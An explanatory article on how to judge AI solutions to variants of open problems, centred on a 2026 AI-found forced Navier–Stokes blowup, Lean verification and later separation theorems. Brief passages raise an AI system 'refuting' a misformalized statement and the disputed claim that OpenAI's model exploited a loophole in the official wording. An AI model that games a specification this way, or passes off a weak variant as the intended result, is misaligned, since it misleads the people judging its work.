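# When AI solves an easier version of an open problem: whether it is progress and how to tell

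## Open problems, their variants and machine-made proofs

An open problem in mathematics is a question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted assumptions that shows a claim holds without exception. Many open problems are conjectures, which are general claims that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. Mathematicians usually settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it. They most often disprove one by finding a counterexample, which is an object the conjecture covers but for which the claim is false.

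In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems. Some of these results turn out to concern a statement that looks like the problem experts had been working on but is easier to settle. Judging such a result requires working out how the two statements relate logically and knowing why anyone asked the question. The logic is elementary, and one old problem about prime numbers is enough to introduce it.

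### Weaker, stronger and equivalent statements

In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed a conjecture to Leonhard Euler. Its modern form is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). The weak Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. It follows from the original. If n is an odd number greater than 5, then n − 3 is even and greater than 2, so by Goldbach's conjecture it is the sum of two primes p and q, and n = 3 + p + q.

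The argument does not work in reverse. To write an even number m as a sum of two primes, one could apply the weak conjecture to m + 3 and get three primes, but nothing guarantees that one of them is 3. Mathematicians call the weak conjecture the weaker statement because it follows from Goldbach's, while nobody knows how to derive Goldbach's from it. (Strictly, any two true statements imply each other, so "weaker" refers to the arguments we know.) The strong conjecture is also much harder to prove. Harald Helfgott proved the weak one in 2013, but his proof left the strong one open.

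Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether they are. The weak Goldbach conjecture has been proved, but changing its "every odd number greater than 5" to "every whole number greater than 5" makes it equivalent to the full Goldbach conjecture, which is still open. The new claim implies the full conjecture because, if m is an even number greater than 2, then m + 2 is the sum of three primes. Three odd numbers add up to an odd number, and m + 2 is even, so one of the primes must be 2 and m is the sum of the other two.

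A variant of an open problem is a statement that resembles it but differs in hypotheses, scope or conclusion. A special case is a variant restricted to some of the objects the problem covers, such as one dimension or one size. Tomás Oliveira e Silva's computer search settled a special case of Goldbach's conjecture by confirming it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Chen Jingrun changed both the scope and the conclusion when he proved in 1973 that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Number theorists count Chen's theorem as a major step towards the conjecture, so calling a result a variant does not imply that it is minor.

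Which variant of a problem is easier depends on whether the aim is to prove or refute it. Narrowing a claim makes it easier to prove because it covers fewer objects, while widening it makes it easier to refute because any added object could be a counterexample. If Goldbach's conjecture covered all whole numbers greater than 2 instead of only the even ones, 11 would refute it, since one of the two primes would have to be 2 and 9 is not prime. The original conjecture is unaffected because 11 is odd. If the claim were instead narrowed to multiples of 1,000, any counterexample to it would also refute the original conjecture.

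Loosening a condition has the same effect as adding objects. For example, making a smooth fluid flow break down is easier if you can push the fluid from outside as well as choose how it starts.

### Three ways to solve a variant

The official statement of a problem is the written text used by a prize committee, problem list or benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) to decide whether someone has solved it. The intended problem is what experts on the question want to know, whether or not the wording captures it. The two usually agree closely enough that nobody needs both terms. A solver can end up with a variant in three ways, which differ in who knew about the gap and when.

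Mathematicians often openly choose to solve a variant as a step toward the original problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the open problem was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can blow up, meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time, for example because a speed grows without bound. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Terence Tao (2014) altered one term of the equations and proved blowup for the altered version. The new term kept the energy balance and obeyed essentially all the same upper bounds as the original. Tao's theorem left the original problem open, but it showed that no argument using only the energy balance and those bounds can prove that real Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, because the same argument would apply to the altered version, where the conclusion is false.

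AI developers use the same tactic. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of AI agents (copies of a language model that use tools and exchange messages) to work on the hardest problems and, deliberately, on some "easier" ones. One of these was the blowup question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in about 50 hours. The company then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

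In other cases the official wording of the problem allows the variant. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Navier–Stokes problem, accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and OpenAI's agents proved the two in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. That wording was public beforehand, but a reader who hears only that the problem has been solved will assume that the experts got the answer they wanted.

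The last route is by accident, when a misprint drops a condition or a solver reads a sentence in a way its author never meant, as has happened with some of the questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Translating a problem into computer code can also cause such accidents. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code has the inequality right but uses natural numbers, which include 0 in that language, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The coded statement is therefore trivially false, and an AI system told to settle it could "refute" Fermat in one line. Such an error, in which the formal statement differs from what the problem means in ordinary language, is called a misformalization.

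### What Lean checks

The language in that example is Lean, a programming language and proof checker now used in much AI-made mathematics. A person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows Lean's rules. The theorem as written in the code is called the formal statement, and the kernel's acceptance shows only that this statement has been proved. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library whose definitions human experts have reviewed. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". People have to judge that by reading the formal statement and every definition it depends on. They also have to judge whether the theorem is new and whether it matters.

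In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, though nobody had read all 17 million lines. Human judgement was concentrated on the short statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib and which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers verified the steps.

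### From olympiads to famous problems

The change took less than a year and a half. Most of these dates come from Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

- July 2025: an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is a gold-medal score. A Google DeepMind system matched it.
- January 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of Erdős's open questions. Mathematicians generally regarded them as low-hanging fruit.
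- May 2026: an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and many thought it worthy of a top journal.
- July 2026: Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a map built from polynomials has an inverse. It refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three up. Experts mostly care about dimension two, which the counterexample does not reach.
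- September 2026: OpenAI released its proof of blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, i.e., those with an outside force.
- October 2026: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company described 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released the Riemann hypothesis proof, and the same day brought proofs of blowup for the unforced Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the new results by how "digested" they were, i.e., how far people had turned them into ideas they could explain and reuse. The Euler proof, which people can read as an ordinary paper, came first.

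By OpenAI's own description, more than a quarter of the October results were variants. Mathematicians routinely prove special cases, so variants are legitimate results, but problems start with how they are announced. Liu asks colleagues not to advertise the solution of a weak or uninteresting variant as major progress on a famous conjecture, and adds that an AI system will not tell its user whether a variant is interesting.

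### Two questions to keep apart

Arguments about these results often run together what a result adds to mathematics and what it shows about the AI system that produced it.

A proof's contribution to mathematics depends on which statement it proves and on what other people can do with it. Even an exact answer to the intended problem can contribute less than hoped. A few days before OpenAI's September release, Tao (2026) wrote that a proof of smoothness or of blowup for Navier–Stokes would not radically change weather prediction or climate modelling, where engineers and scientists already know well what their simulations can and cannot do. The hope had been that work on the problem would lead to further progress in the field. Tao feared a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Researchers learned from the 2014 theorem about an artificial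 equation which proofs to stop attempting, so that theorem may have done more for further progress than some full solutions will.

What a result shows about the system depends on how many problems the system tried, how much computing it used, how much people helped, and whether the answer was already in the literature, none of which appears in the theorem. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat resource use and human contribution as separate from originality and significance in setting out the evidence a research claim needs. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof as a report on the progress of its models and did not intend to claim the prize. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came 88 hours after the first agents started. Those figures help in judging the system whether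 or not the forced equations were the ones experts cared about.

The October release is harder to interpret this way. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. For the rest, outsiders can study the mathematics but have little way to tell how much of the work the model did unaided.

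## Navier–Stokes: the statement that was proved and the one experts wanted

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as a continuous substance with a velocity u and a pressure p at every point x and time t. For a fluid of constant density, such as water, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It has two parts because the velocity at a fixed point can change over time (∂u/∂t) and because the parcel can drift to a place where the fluid moves differently ((u·∇)u). The right side is the total force on the parcel per unit of mass. The term ν∆u is friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity, and the positive number ν is the viscosity. The term −∇p is the push from high pressure towards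 low. The last term, f, is any external force, such as gravity or stirring. The second equation means that fluid enters any small region as fast as it leaves.

The term (u·∇)u makes the equations hard. Doubling every velocity doubles the friction term but quadruples this one, so in a fast flow friction might be too weak to keep the flow smooth. Mathematicians have long known that this cannot happen in two dimensions. In three dimensions, they knew that an unforced flow stays smooth forever if it starts slowly enough, and that any smooth start gives a smooth flow for at least a short time.

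### The four official statements

Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. The institute's current copy, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), requires the starting velocity and the force to be smooth, meaning that they have derivatives of every order. Both must fade at large distances faster than any inverse power of the distance, and the force must also fade with time. A solution counts only if it stays smooth forever and its total kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound. In the periodic version, the flow repeats in every unit cube of space, which avoids problems at large distances.

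A solver then has to prove one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every permitted starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Periodic | None | The same as A, for repeating flows |
| C | Infinite | Any permitted smooth force | For at least one starting velocity and one force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
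| D | Periodic | Any permitted smooth force | The same as C, for repeating flows |

Fefferman chose this form "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Someone trying to prove smoothness can ignore outside forces, and someone trying to prove breakdown can choose a force that helps, so each has the easier of two possible theorems to prove.

### Why A and C are not opposites

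A is false exactly when some unforced flow breaks down. In that case C is true, because C permits a force of zero. But a proof of C may depend on a nonzero force, and such a proof leaves open whether any unforced flow breaks down.

Three combinations were therefore possible:

- A is true and C is false. Flows stay smooth under every permitted force.
- A and C are both true. Every flow stays smooth when left alone, but a suitable force can break one.
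- A is false and C is true. Some flow breaks down without any help.

A and C cannot both be false, but they could both be true. In that case, the institute could in principle have received two correct solutions, one proving smoothness and the other breakdown. A proof of C therefore does not rule out A. The same is true of B and D.

Terence Tao studied how the versions depend on one another in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* (2011). He proved that A and B, the official smoothness statements, would both have followed from a single result about forced periodic flows. The result needed was that the equations have exactly one lasting solution, which varies continuously with the starting velocity and the force, whenever the starting velocity and its first derivatives have a finite mean square.

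Deriving forced smoothness from unforced smoothness is much harder. Tao could do it only in the periodic case, and only because of a gap in the official wording. Fefferman's original text required the velocity to repeat from cube to cube, but not the pressure. A pressure that falls steadily in one direction accelerates the whole fluid uniformly. Roughly speaking, this can sweep the fluid past the pattern of the outside force so quickly that the pushes average out. Tao proved that forced and unforced periodic smoothness are equivalent if the pressure need not repeat.

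Under the original wording, then, D was the exact opposite of B, so proving it required showing that some unforced periodic flow breaks down. Fefferman's errata now add the missing condition that the pressure must also be periodic. This makes D easier to prove, because a proof must show that no smooth solution exists, and the added condition leaves fewer solutions to rule out.

### The program of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

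Most of the experts who hoped to find a blowup were looking for one without an outside force. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published in June 2026, describes their usual plan of finding a blowup in the frictionless Euler equations first and then adding friction. "The natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler," the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine. A team including Gómez-Serrano and researchers at Google DeepMind had used AI to locate a likely Euler blowup in a simulated cylinder of fluid. In February 2026, Vlad Vicol and two colleagues proved that practically any Euler blowup with that kind of symmetry around an axis would disappear once friction was added. The article does not mention outside forces.

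Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years trying to design a force that would drive a fluid to blowup while remaining well behaved itself. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where N is the law of motion, u is the flow and f is the force.

1. Start with a flow u₁ that varies gently in space, and the gentle force f₁ that sustains it.
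2. Add a correction u₂ that oscillates over much shorter distances and becomes important only near the intended blowup time. The new flow u₁ + u₂ needs a slightly different force, f₁ + f₂.
3. Choose u₂ so that the law of motion almost produces it unaided. Then u₂ can be large while f₂ is tiny.
4. Repeat with ever finer oscillations. In the limit the flow blows up, but the sum of all the small forces stays smooth.

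The last step is delicate because taking a derivative of a wave multiplies its size by its frequency. For the total force to have derivatives of every order, the corrections to it must shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows. A rough force, which needs only a few derivatives, is much easier to get. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa got a smooth force for the porous medium equation, which describes fluid seeping through something like sand, but their Euler blowups needed a rough force.

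Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the approach with Levent Alpöge, using language models heavily. According to Scientific American, their main success, a blowup of the Euler equations, came on 15 August 2026. They released it on 7 September, with Lean proofs of smooth-force blowup for the Euler equations, the porous medium equation and the Boussinesq equations, which describe flows driven by small differences in density. Tao saw forced blowup as a step toward blowup without a force. He wrote that their variant of the method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes, and that it should eventually be possible to remove the force.

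### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI announced its result the next day. The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that for every viscosity ν > 0, there is a smooth force f, equal to zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded period of time, and a flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations with that force from time 0 up to time 1. The fluid starts at rest. Before time 1, the flow is smooth, stays within a fixed bounded region, and has bounded kinetic energy, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches.

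The breakdown of the constructed flow does not by itself prove statement C, because a different flow with the same initial conditions and force might stay smooth. OpenAI's proof rules this out by comparing the constructed flow with any such smooth flow of bounded energy. The difference between the two starts at zero, and an energy estimate shows that it stays zero until time 1. The second flow's speed would therefore also become unbounded, which is impossible for a flow that is smooth at time 1.

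D then takes little extra work because the whole construction fits in a bounded region. OpenAI shrinks it to fit inside a unit cube, adjusts times and speeds to match, and puts a copy in every cube. The copies never touch, so the equations still hold, and the pressure repeats as the erratum requires. A and B could still be true, but combined with Tao's theorem of 2011, the result rules out one way of proving them, which was to show that forced periodic flows never break down.

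The force is easy to miss because it isn't mentioned in the abstract, which describes a solution that "starts from rest" and develops unbounded velocity. An expert can infer the force, since a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it. The force is explicit in both the introduction and the company's announcement.

OpenAI also described how its system found the proof. On 1 September it set groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems. For Navier–Stokes, it suggested versions A and B, which assert smoothness, to some groups and versions C and D, which assert breakdown, to others. Once it had the unforced Euler blowup, the company moved agents from the remaining prize problems to Navier–Stokes. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others. The successful group of about 10,000 agents had its answer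 on 5 September, after 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model than the one that found the proof, needed 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

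Buckmaster said that OpenAI began only after information about his unpublished work with Alpöge had reached the company. He also said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts the two had put into Codex. OpenAI says it had heard only a rumour and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. But it says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

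### The force as a remainder

Anyone who can choose the force can make any flow that conserves volume satisfy the equations, even one whose speed becomes infinite. Substituting the flow and any pressure into the equations leaves a difference between the two sides, and that difference can be used as the force, f. Normally, though, a flow that speeds up without limit needs a force that also grows without limit, and the official conditions exclude such a force. OpenAI had to find a flow that becomes infinitely fast while the force it needs stays smooth.

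A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. Let v be a number that changes with time according to dv/dt = v² + f, where f is the force. Suppose we want v to become infinite at time 1. If we choose v = 1/(1 − t)², the force is dv/dt − v² = 2/(1 − t)³ − 1/(1 − t)⁴, which becomes infinite too. If we choose v = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t)² instead, both dv/dt and v² contain the term 1/(1 − t)², which cancels, leaving f = −4(1 − t) − (1 − t)⁴. This force is smooth and equals zero at time 1, although v is infinite there.

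The force is unnecessary in this simple equation, because v = 1/(1 − t) blows up with f = 0. In September, nobody had found a force-free solution of Navier–Stokes that blows up.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and flows out along it, both up and down, while the central column gets narrower and shorter and the fluid in it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the column's width shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its top speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2). When a millionth of the time remains, the column is about a thousand times narrower than at first and the fluid in it is moving a little more than a thousand times faster. The column's kinetic energy still falls to zero because its volume shrinks so quickly.

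Inside the column, acceleration, pressure and friction balance to a good approximation. Far from the column, the flow circles the axis and satisfies the equations exactly with no force. The two flows do not match in the ring between these regions, and joining them there would require a force that becomes infinite at time 1.

OpenAI makes the fluid itself do this by adding brief, finely oscillating pulses inside the ring. An extremely weak outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex, until friction damps it. As they grow, the pulses carry momentum from one part of the ring to another. OpenAI tunes this transport to cancel the infinite part of the missing force. It then adds a long series of corrections to remove the smaller infinite terms that remain, using ever finer pulses as time 1 approaches.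 The remaining outside force also sets the fluid in motion at the beginning and confines the flow to a bounded region. At the exact place and time of the blowup, the force and all its derivatives are zero.

The company drew a fair contrast with "putting in an infinite force by hand". The enormous accelerations near the end come from the fluid's own motion and pressure, and a force that dies away at the singularity cannot supply them directly. But this construction still needs the weak force, because without the small pushes that start the pulses, nothing in it would cancel the mismatch in the ring.

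The approach has much in common with that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Both add finer and finer oscillations and treat the force as a small remainder. The survey of earlier work in OpenAI's paper does not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. It does cite a result by Albritton, Brué and Colombo, who used a force to show that the same initial state can lead to two different flows if solutions need not be smooth. Choosing a force to suit the purpose was therefore already an accepted technique in the field.

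### Whether it was the right problem

The first reports treated the prize problem as solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the result, if it held up, would be by far the most important proof an AI model had found. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics.

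Two weeks later, Howlett (2026) reported a different doubt in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, which was that many experts found the use of a force unnatural. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that the proof settles the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". Silvestre and OpenAI agree about the theorem, which fits the official statement exactly. Silvestre objects that the official statement does not match the intended problem. Fefferman's text gives some support to this reading. In surveying what mathematicians knew, Fefferman contrasts A and B with the existence of a starting velocity that leads to blowup, and does not include the force.

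Córdoba defended the forced version, telling Howlett that including a force makes complete sense because "all fluids we know of are under some kind of external force." Martínez-Zoroa agreed that most other groups had been working without one.

Córdoba's argument is a good reason to study the equations with a force in them, but it gives less support for using this particular force. Fefferman's example is gravity, which changes only the pressure, not the motion, in a fluid of constant density that fills all of space. Proving C requires only one suitable force, and OpenAI built one to match its flow down to the finest pulses, which is not a force that stirring with a spoon would produce.

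A force can keep correcting the flow at every point and every moment until the blowup, whereas a starting velocity is chosen once and the equations determine everything after that. Mathematicians who want to know whether fluid motion can destroy its own smoothness have good reason to care about this difference. Silvestre's case is therefore the stronger one on this point, even though a proof of unforced blowup could also be called contrived because it needs only one carefully chosen starting velocity.

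Howlett also wrote that the language model had found and exploited a loophole in the question. OpenAI's account does not support that. C and D had been in the official text since 2000, and the company's researchers chose to give them to some of the agents. It was up to the people who announced and reported the result to judge how much weight it deserved.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not taken a side. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September, it welcomes the news that the problem "has apparently been settled", calls the evaluation "deliberately unhurried" and does not mention the force. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. The prize therefore cannot be awarded before late 2028. The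 institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), posted on 4 December after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, came far too early for a decision on either problem.

The rules also allow the institute to include in an award people who did crucial earlier work but did not write the final proof. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, pointed out this clause and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

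By late September specialists were considering whether the equations might break down only when a force acts on the fluid, a possibility that few had thought about before, according to Howlett. A and C would then both be true. Three mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without its force. The possibility stayed open until the proof for the unforced equations that Tao reported on 20 November.

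## What later theorems showed about the gap between the two Navier–Stokes problems

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how close a variant is to the intended problem. Some theorems show that a solution of one problem would also solve another. Tao's 2011 theorem, for example, derived statements A and B from a single claim about forced periodic flows. A separation theorem shows instead that the answer to the variant, or a method that works for it, does not carry over to the intended problem. For Navier–Stokes, the strongest possible separation would have been a proof that unforced flows never blow up, since OpenAI had shown that forced ones can, but the first separation theorem to appear was about the method.

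Later in September 2026, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a flow sharing two features of OpenAI's cannot blow up without an outside force. Their theorem also covers nonzero forces that are analytic, not merely smooth.

### Smooth and analytic functions

A smooth function (one with derivatives of every order) is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near each point. The Taylor series is the infinite polynomial built from the function's derivatives at that point. Polynomials, sin x and eˣ are analytic.

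The standard example of a function that is smooth but not analytic is g(x) = e^(−1/x²), with g(0) = 0. This function is very flat near zero (at x = 0.1 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), and all its derivatives at zero are zero. Its Taylor series there is therefore 0 + 0x + 0x² + …, which is zero for every x. But g is positive everywhere except at x = 0, so the series gives the wrong value at every other point.

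Unlike smooth functions in general, an analytic function that is zero throughout some small interval is zero everywhere. This identity theorem also holds in three dimensions, with a small ball in place of the interval. An analytic force therefore cannot be zero outside a bounded region unless it is zero throughout space. OpenAI's force is zero outside a bounded region but not everywhere, so it is smooth but not analytic. Near the blowup it behaves rather like g, in that all its derivatives are zero at the singular point but the force is not zero throughout any region around it.

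### The theorem and its proof

Let τ again be the time left before the supposed blowup. The theorem has three hypotheses.

- **A symmetric core.** At every earlier time, the flow is exactly symmetric about an axis inside some ball around the singular point. The ball may shrink at any rate. In OpenAI's flow its radius is proportional to √τ.
- **Growth that depends on direction.** After averaging over all rotations about the axis, the speed towards or away from the axis is at most a constant times τ^(−1/2). The speeds around the axis and along it are at most a constant times τ^(−1/2−h), where h lies between 0 and 1/2 (in OpenAI's flow it is below 1/100). Similar limits apply to the first two derivatives, which may grow faster across the column than along it.
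- **A well-behaved force.** The force is analytic in space at each time before the blowup, and the force and its first two derivatives in space stay within a fixed bound right up to it.

Under these hypotheses the speed stays bounded near the singular point, so there is no blowup. A force of zero satisfies the third hypothesis, so the theorem covers unforced flows.

The proof first shows that the symmetry of the core extends to the whole region. If the force is analytic, then the velocity is also analytic at every time before the blowup, by a classical theorem of Kahane. The difference between the flow and a copy of it rotated about the axis by any angle is therefore analytic too. This difference is zero inside the core, where rotation changes nothing, so by the identity theorem it is zero throughout the region. The flow is therefore symmetric about the axis everywhere in the region and cannot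 contain OpenAI's pulses, which vary around the axis and occupy only the ring outside the core.

A short calculation shows why OpenAI's flow needs the pulses. A parcel's angular momentum per unit of mass is its speed around the axis times its distance from the axis. In a symmetric flow, neighbouring rings of fluid exchange angular momentum only through friction, which evens out differences. Only an outside force can then raise the largest value, and a bounded force can add only a limited amount in a limited time. But in OpenAI's flow, the fluid at a distance of about τ^(1/2) circles the axis at a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h). The product is τ^(−h), which grows without limit, so the pulses have to supply the extra angular momentum.

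A flow with a slower swirl would escape this calculation. To cover every symmetric flow within the growth limits, Constantin and colleagues suppose that the fluid keeps being stretched at a rate comparable to 1/τ, and derive a contradiction:

1. They magnify the flow at times closer and closer to the blowup, using different scales across and along the axis, so that the column always appears the same size.
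2. Magnification multiplies the angular momentum by τ^h, which tends to zero. In the limit, the swirl no longer drives the rest of the motion.
3. The remaining spin of the fluid, in planes containing the axis, then merely drifts with the flow and diffuses away from or towards the axis. It was vanishingly small in the distant past, and nothing creates more, so it is zero.
4. A bounded flow with no spin and no compression is uniform and does not stretch anything, which contradicts the starting assumption.

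The stretching rate therefore becomes small compared with 1/τ. A speed that grows at a relative rate of at most η/τ never exceeds a constant times τ^(−η), and here η can be arbitrarily small. Because this growth is so slow, a final estimate can show that the speed stays bounded.

### What the theorem rules out

Nobody can simply remove the force near the singular point of OpenAI's flow or replace it with an analytic one. The same is true of any other construction with a symmetric core, the same growth limits and a force whose second derivatives stay bounded. This is consistent with OpenAI's theorem, because statement C permits smooth forces that aren't analytic.

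The result proves that OpenAI's method cannot work without its force, if "method" means a flow with both features, but it does not rule out extending the method to the unforced equations. The core of OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric because the company confined the pulses to the ring with cutoff functions, which are smooth but not analytic. An unforced flow whose pulses leaked slightly into the core would not satisfy the theorem's first hypothesis. Constantin and colleagues can exclude such a leak only if the whole asymmetric part of the flow and its first three derivatives stay bounded up to the blowup, a condition OpenAI's pulses do not meet. The theorem also leaves open flows that grow at other rates and flows with no symmetry.

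A theorem that separates a variant from the intended problem must fail for the variant, or it would contradict the existing solution. Here, the requirement that the force be analytic keeps the two results consistent. Zhang (2026), in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, dropped that requirement and excluded a class of blowups "with or without smooth, compactly supported forces". The excluded flows closely resemble OpenAI's. Zhang thought OpenAI's flow might meet all the conditions for exclusion, but had not finished reading OpenAI's paper and did not claim a counterexample. Since Lean has accepted OpenAI's proof, either the flow violates a condition or Zhang's argument contains an error. The flow may violate the condition that it settle towards a limiting shape when suitably magnified, because its pulses keep getting finer.

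### Blowup with a very small force

The two problems look much closer if we measure the gap by the size of the force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 27 November 2026) reworks OpenAI's proof, which Lei and Ren had already explained in two papers, starting with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026). The new proof builds the vortex in a finite number of steps, where the original needed an infinite sum of corrections. It also finds the corrections to the pulses by solving one equation for each group of neighbouring scales, instead of adding them one after another.

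Lei and Ren also prove that the force can be as weak as one likes. For every ε > 0 there is a smooth starting velocity and a smooth force, smaller than ε at every place and time, that together produce a blowup.

The idea is to restart the flow shortly before it blows up, when time τ remains, then enlarge all distances by a factor of 1/√τ and stretch time so that the remaining time becomes 1. The equations still hold if the speeds are multiplied by √τ and the force by τ^(3/2). If τ is one millionth, the force becomes a billion times weaker. Lei and Ren also make the force small in a measure of its total effect that this rescaling leaves unchanged, so the weakening is more than a change of units. That measure shrinks because hardly any of the original force remains to act.

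In exchange, the fluid starts with a flow already close to blowing up instead of starting from rest. No single starting flow works for every ε, so one cannot simply set ε to zero and obtain an unforced blowup.

Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, kept the starting velocity fixed and asked how common the harmful forces are. A set of forces is dense if every permitted force has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. To find a harmful force near a given one, they take the smooth flow that the given force produces and insert a tiny copy of OpenAI's blowup:

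1. Bring the fluid to rest inside a very small ball, shortly before the chosen blowup time, without compressing it anywhere.
2. Place a copy of OpenAI's flow, shrunk by a factor ε, in the still fluid. The two flows do not overlap, so they do not disturb each other.
3. Add to the original force whatever these changes require.

The shrunken copy needs a force 1/ε³ times as strong as the original, but only in a volume proportional to ε³ and for a time proportional to ε². One way to measure a force is to integrate its square over space, take the square root, and then integrate the result over time. By that measure, the copy's force is ε^(−3) × ε^(3/2) × ε² = ε^(1/2) times the original, which shrinks to zero as ε does, even though the peak strength grows without limit.

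A stricter measure of the force's size also counts how sharply the force varies. If the measure includes s derivatives (s can be a fraction), the size becomes roughly ε^(1/2−s), which still shrinks with ε when s is less than 1/2. Cao and colleagues proved that 1/2 is the exact threshold for a fluid starting at rest. Forces that cause blowup by a given time are dense when s < 1/2, but when s is 1/2 or more, every sufficiently small force leaves the flow smooth up to that time.

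So below the threshold, for any permitted starting velocity, there are harmful forces arbitrarily close to zero. Zero itself could still have been harmless, just as √2 is not a fraction even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorem of Constantin and colleagues gives a reason why zero might have been an exception, since zero is an analytic force and the forces made from OpenAI's flow are not.

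### Unforced blowup without friction

With no force, the fluid's motion follows entirely from its starting velocity. OpenAI's agents had already found a blowup without force in September, for the frictionless Euler equations. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* gives a smooth starting velocity, zero outside a bounded region, from which the velocity gradient becomes unbounded in finite time. The gradient measures how sharply the velocity changes from one point to the next.

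The construction begins with a smooth shear flow, in which neighbouring layers slide past each other. The shear amplifies a small packet of fine ripples near the centre until the packet produces a stronger shear of its own. That shear amplifies a still finer packet, and so on. The stages get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

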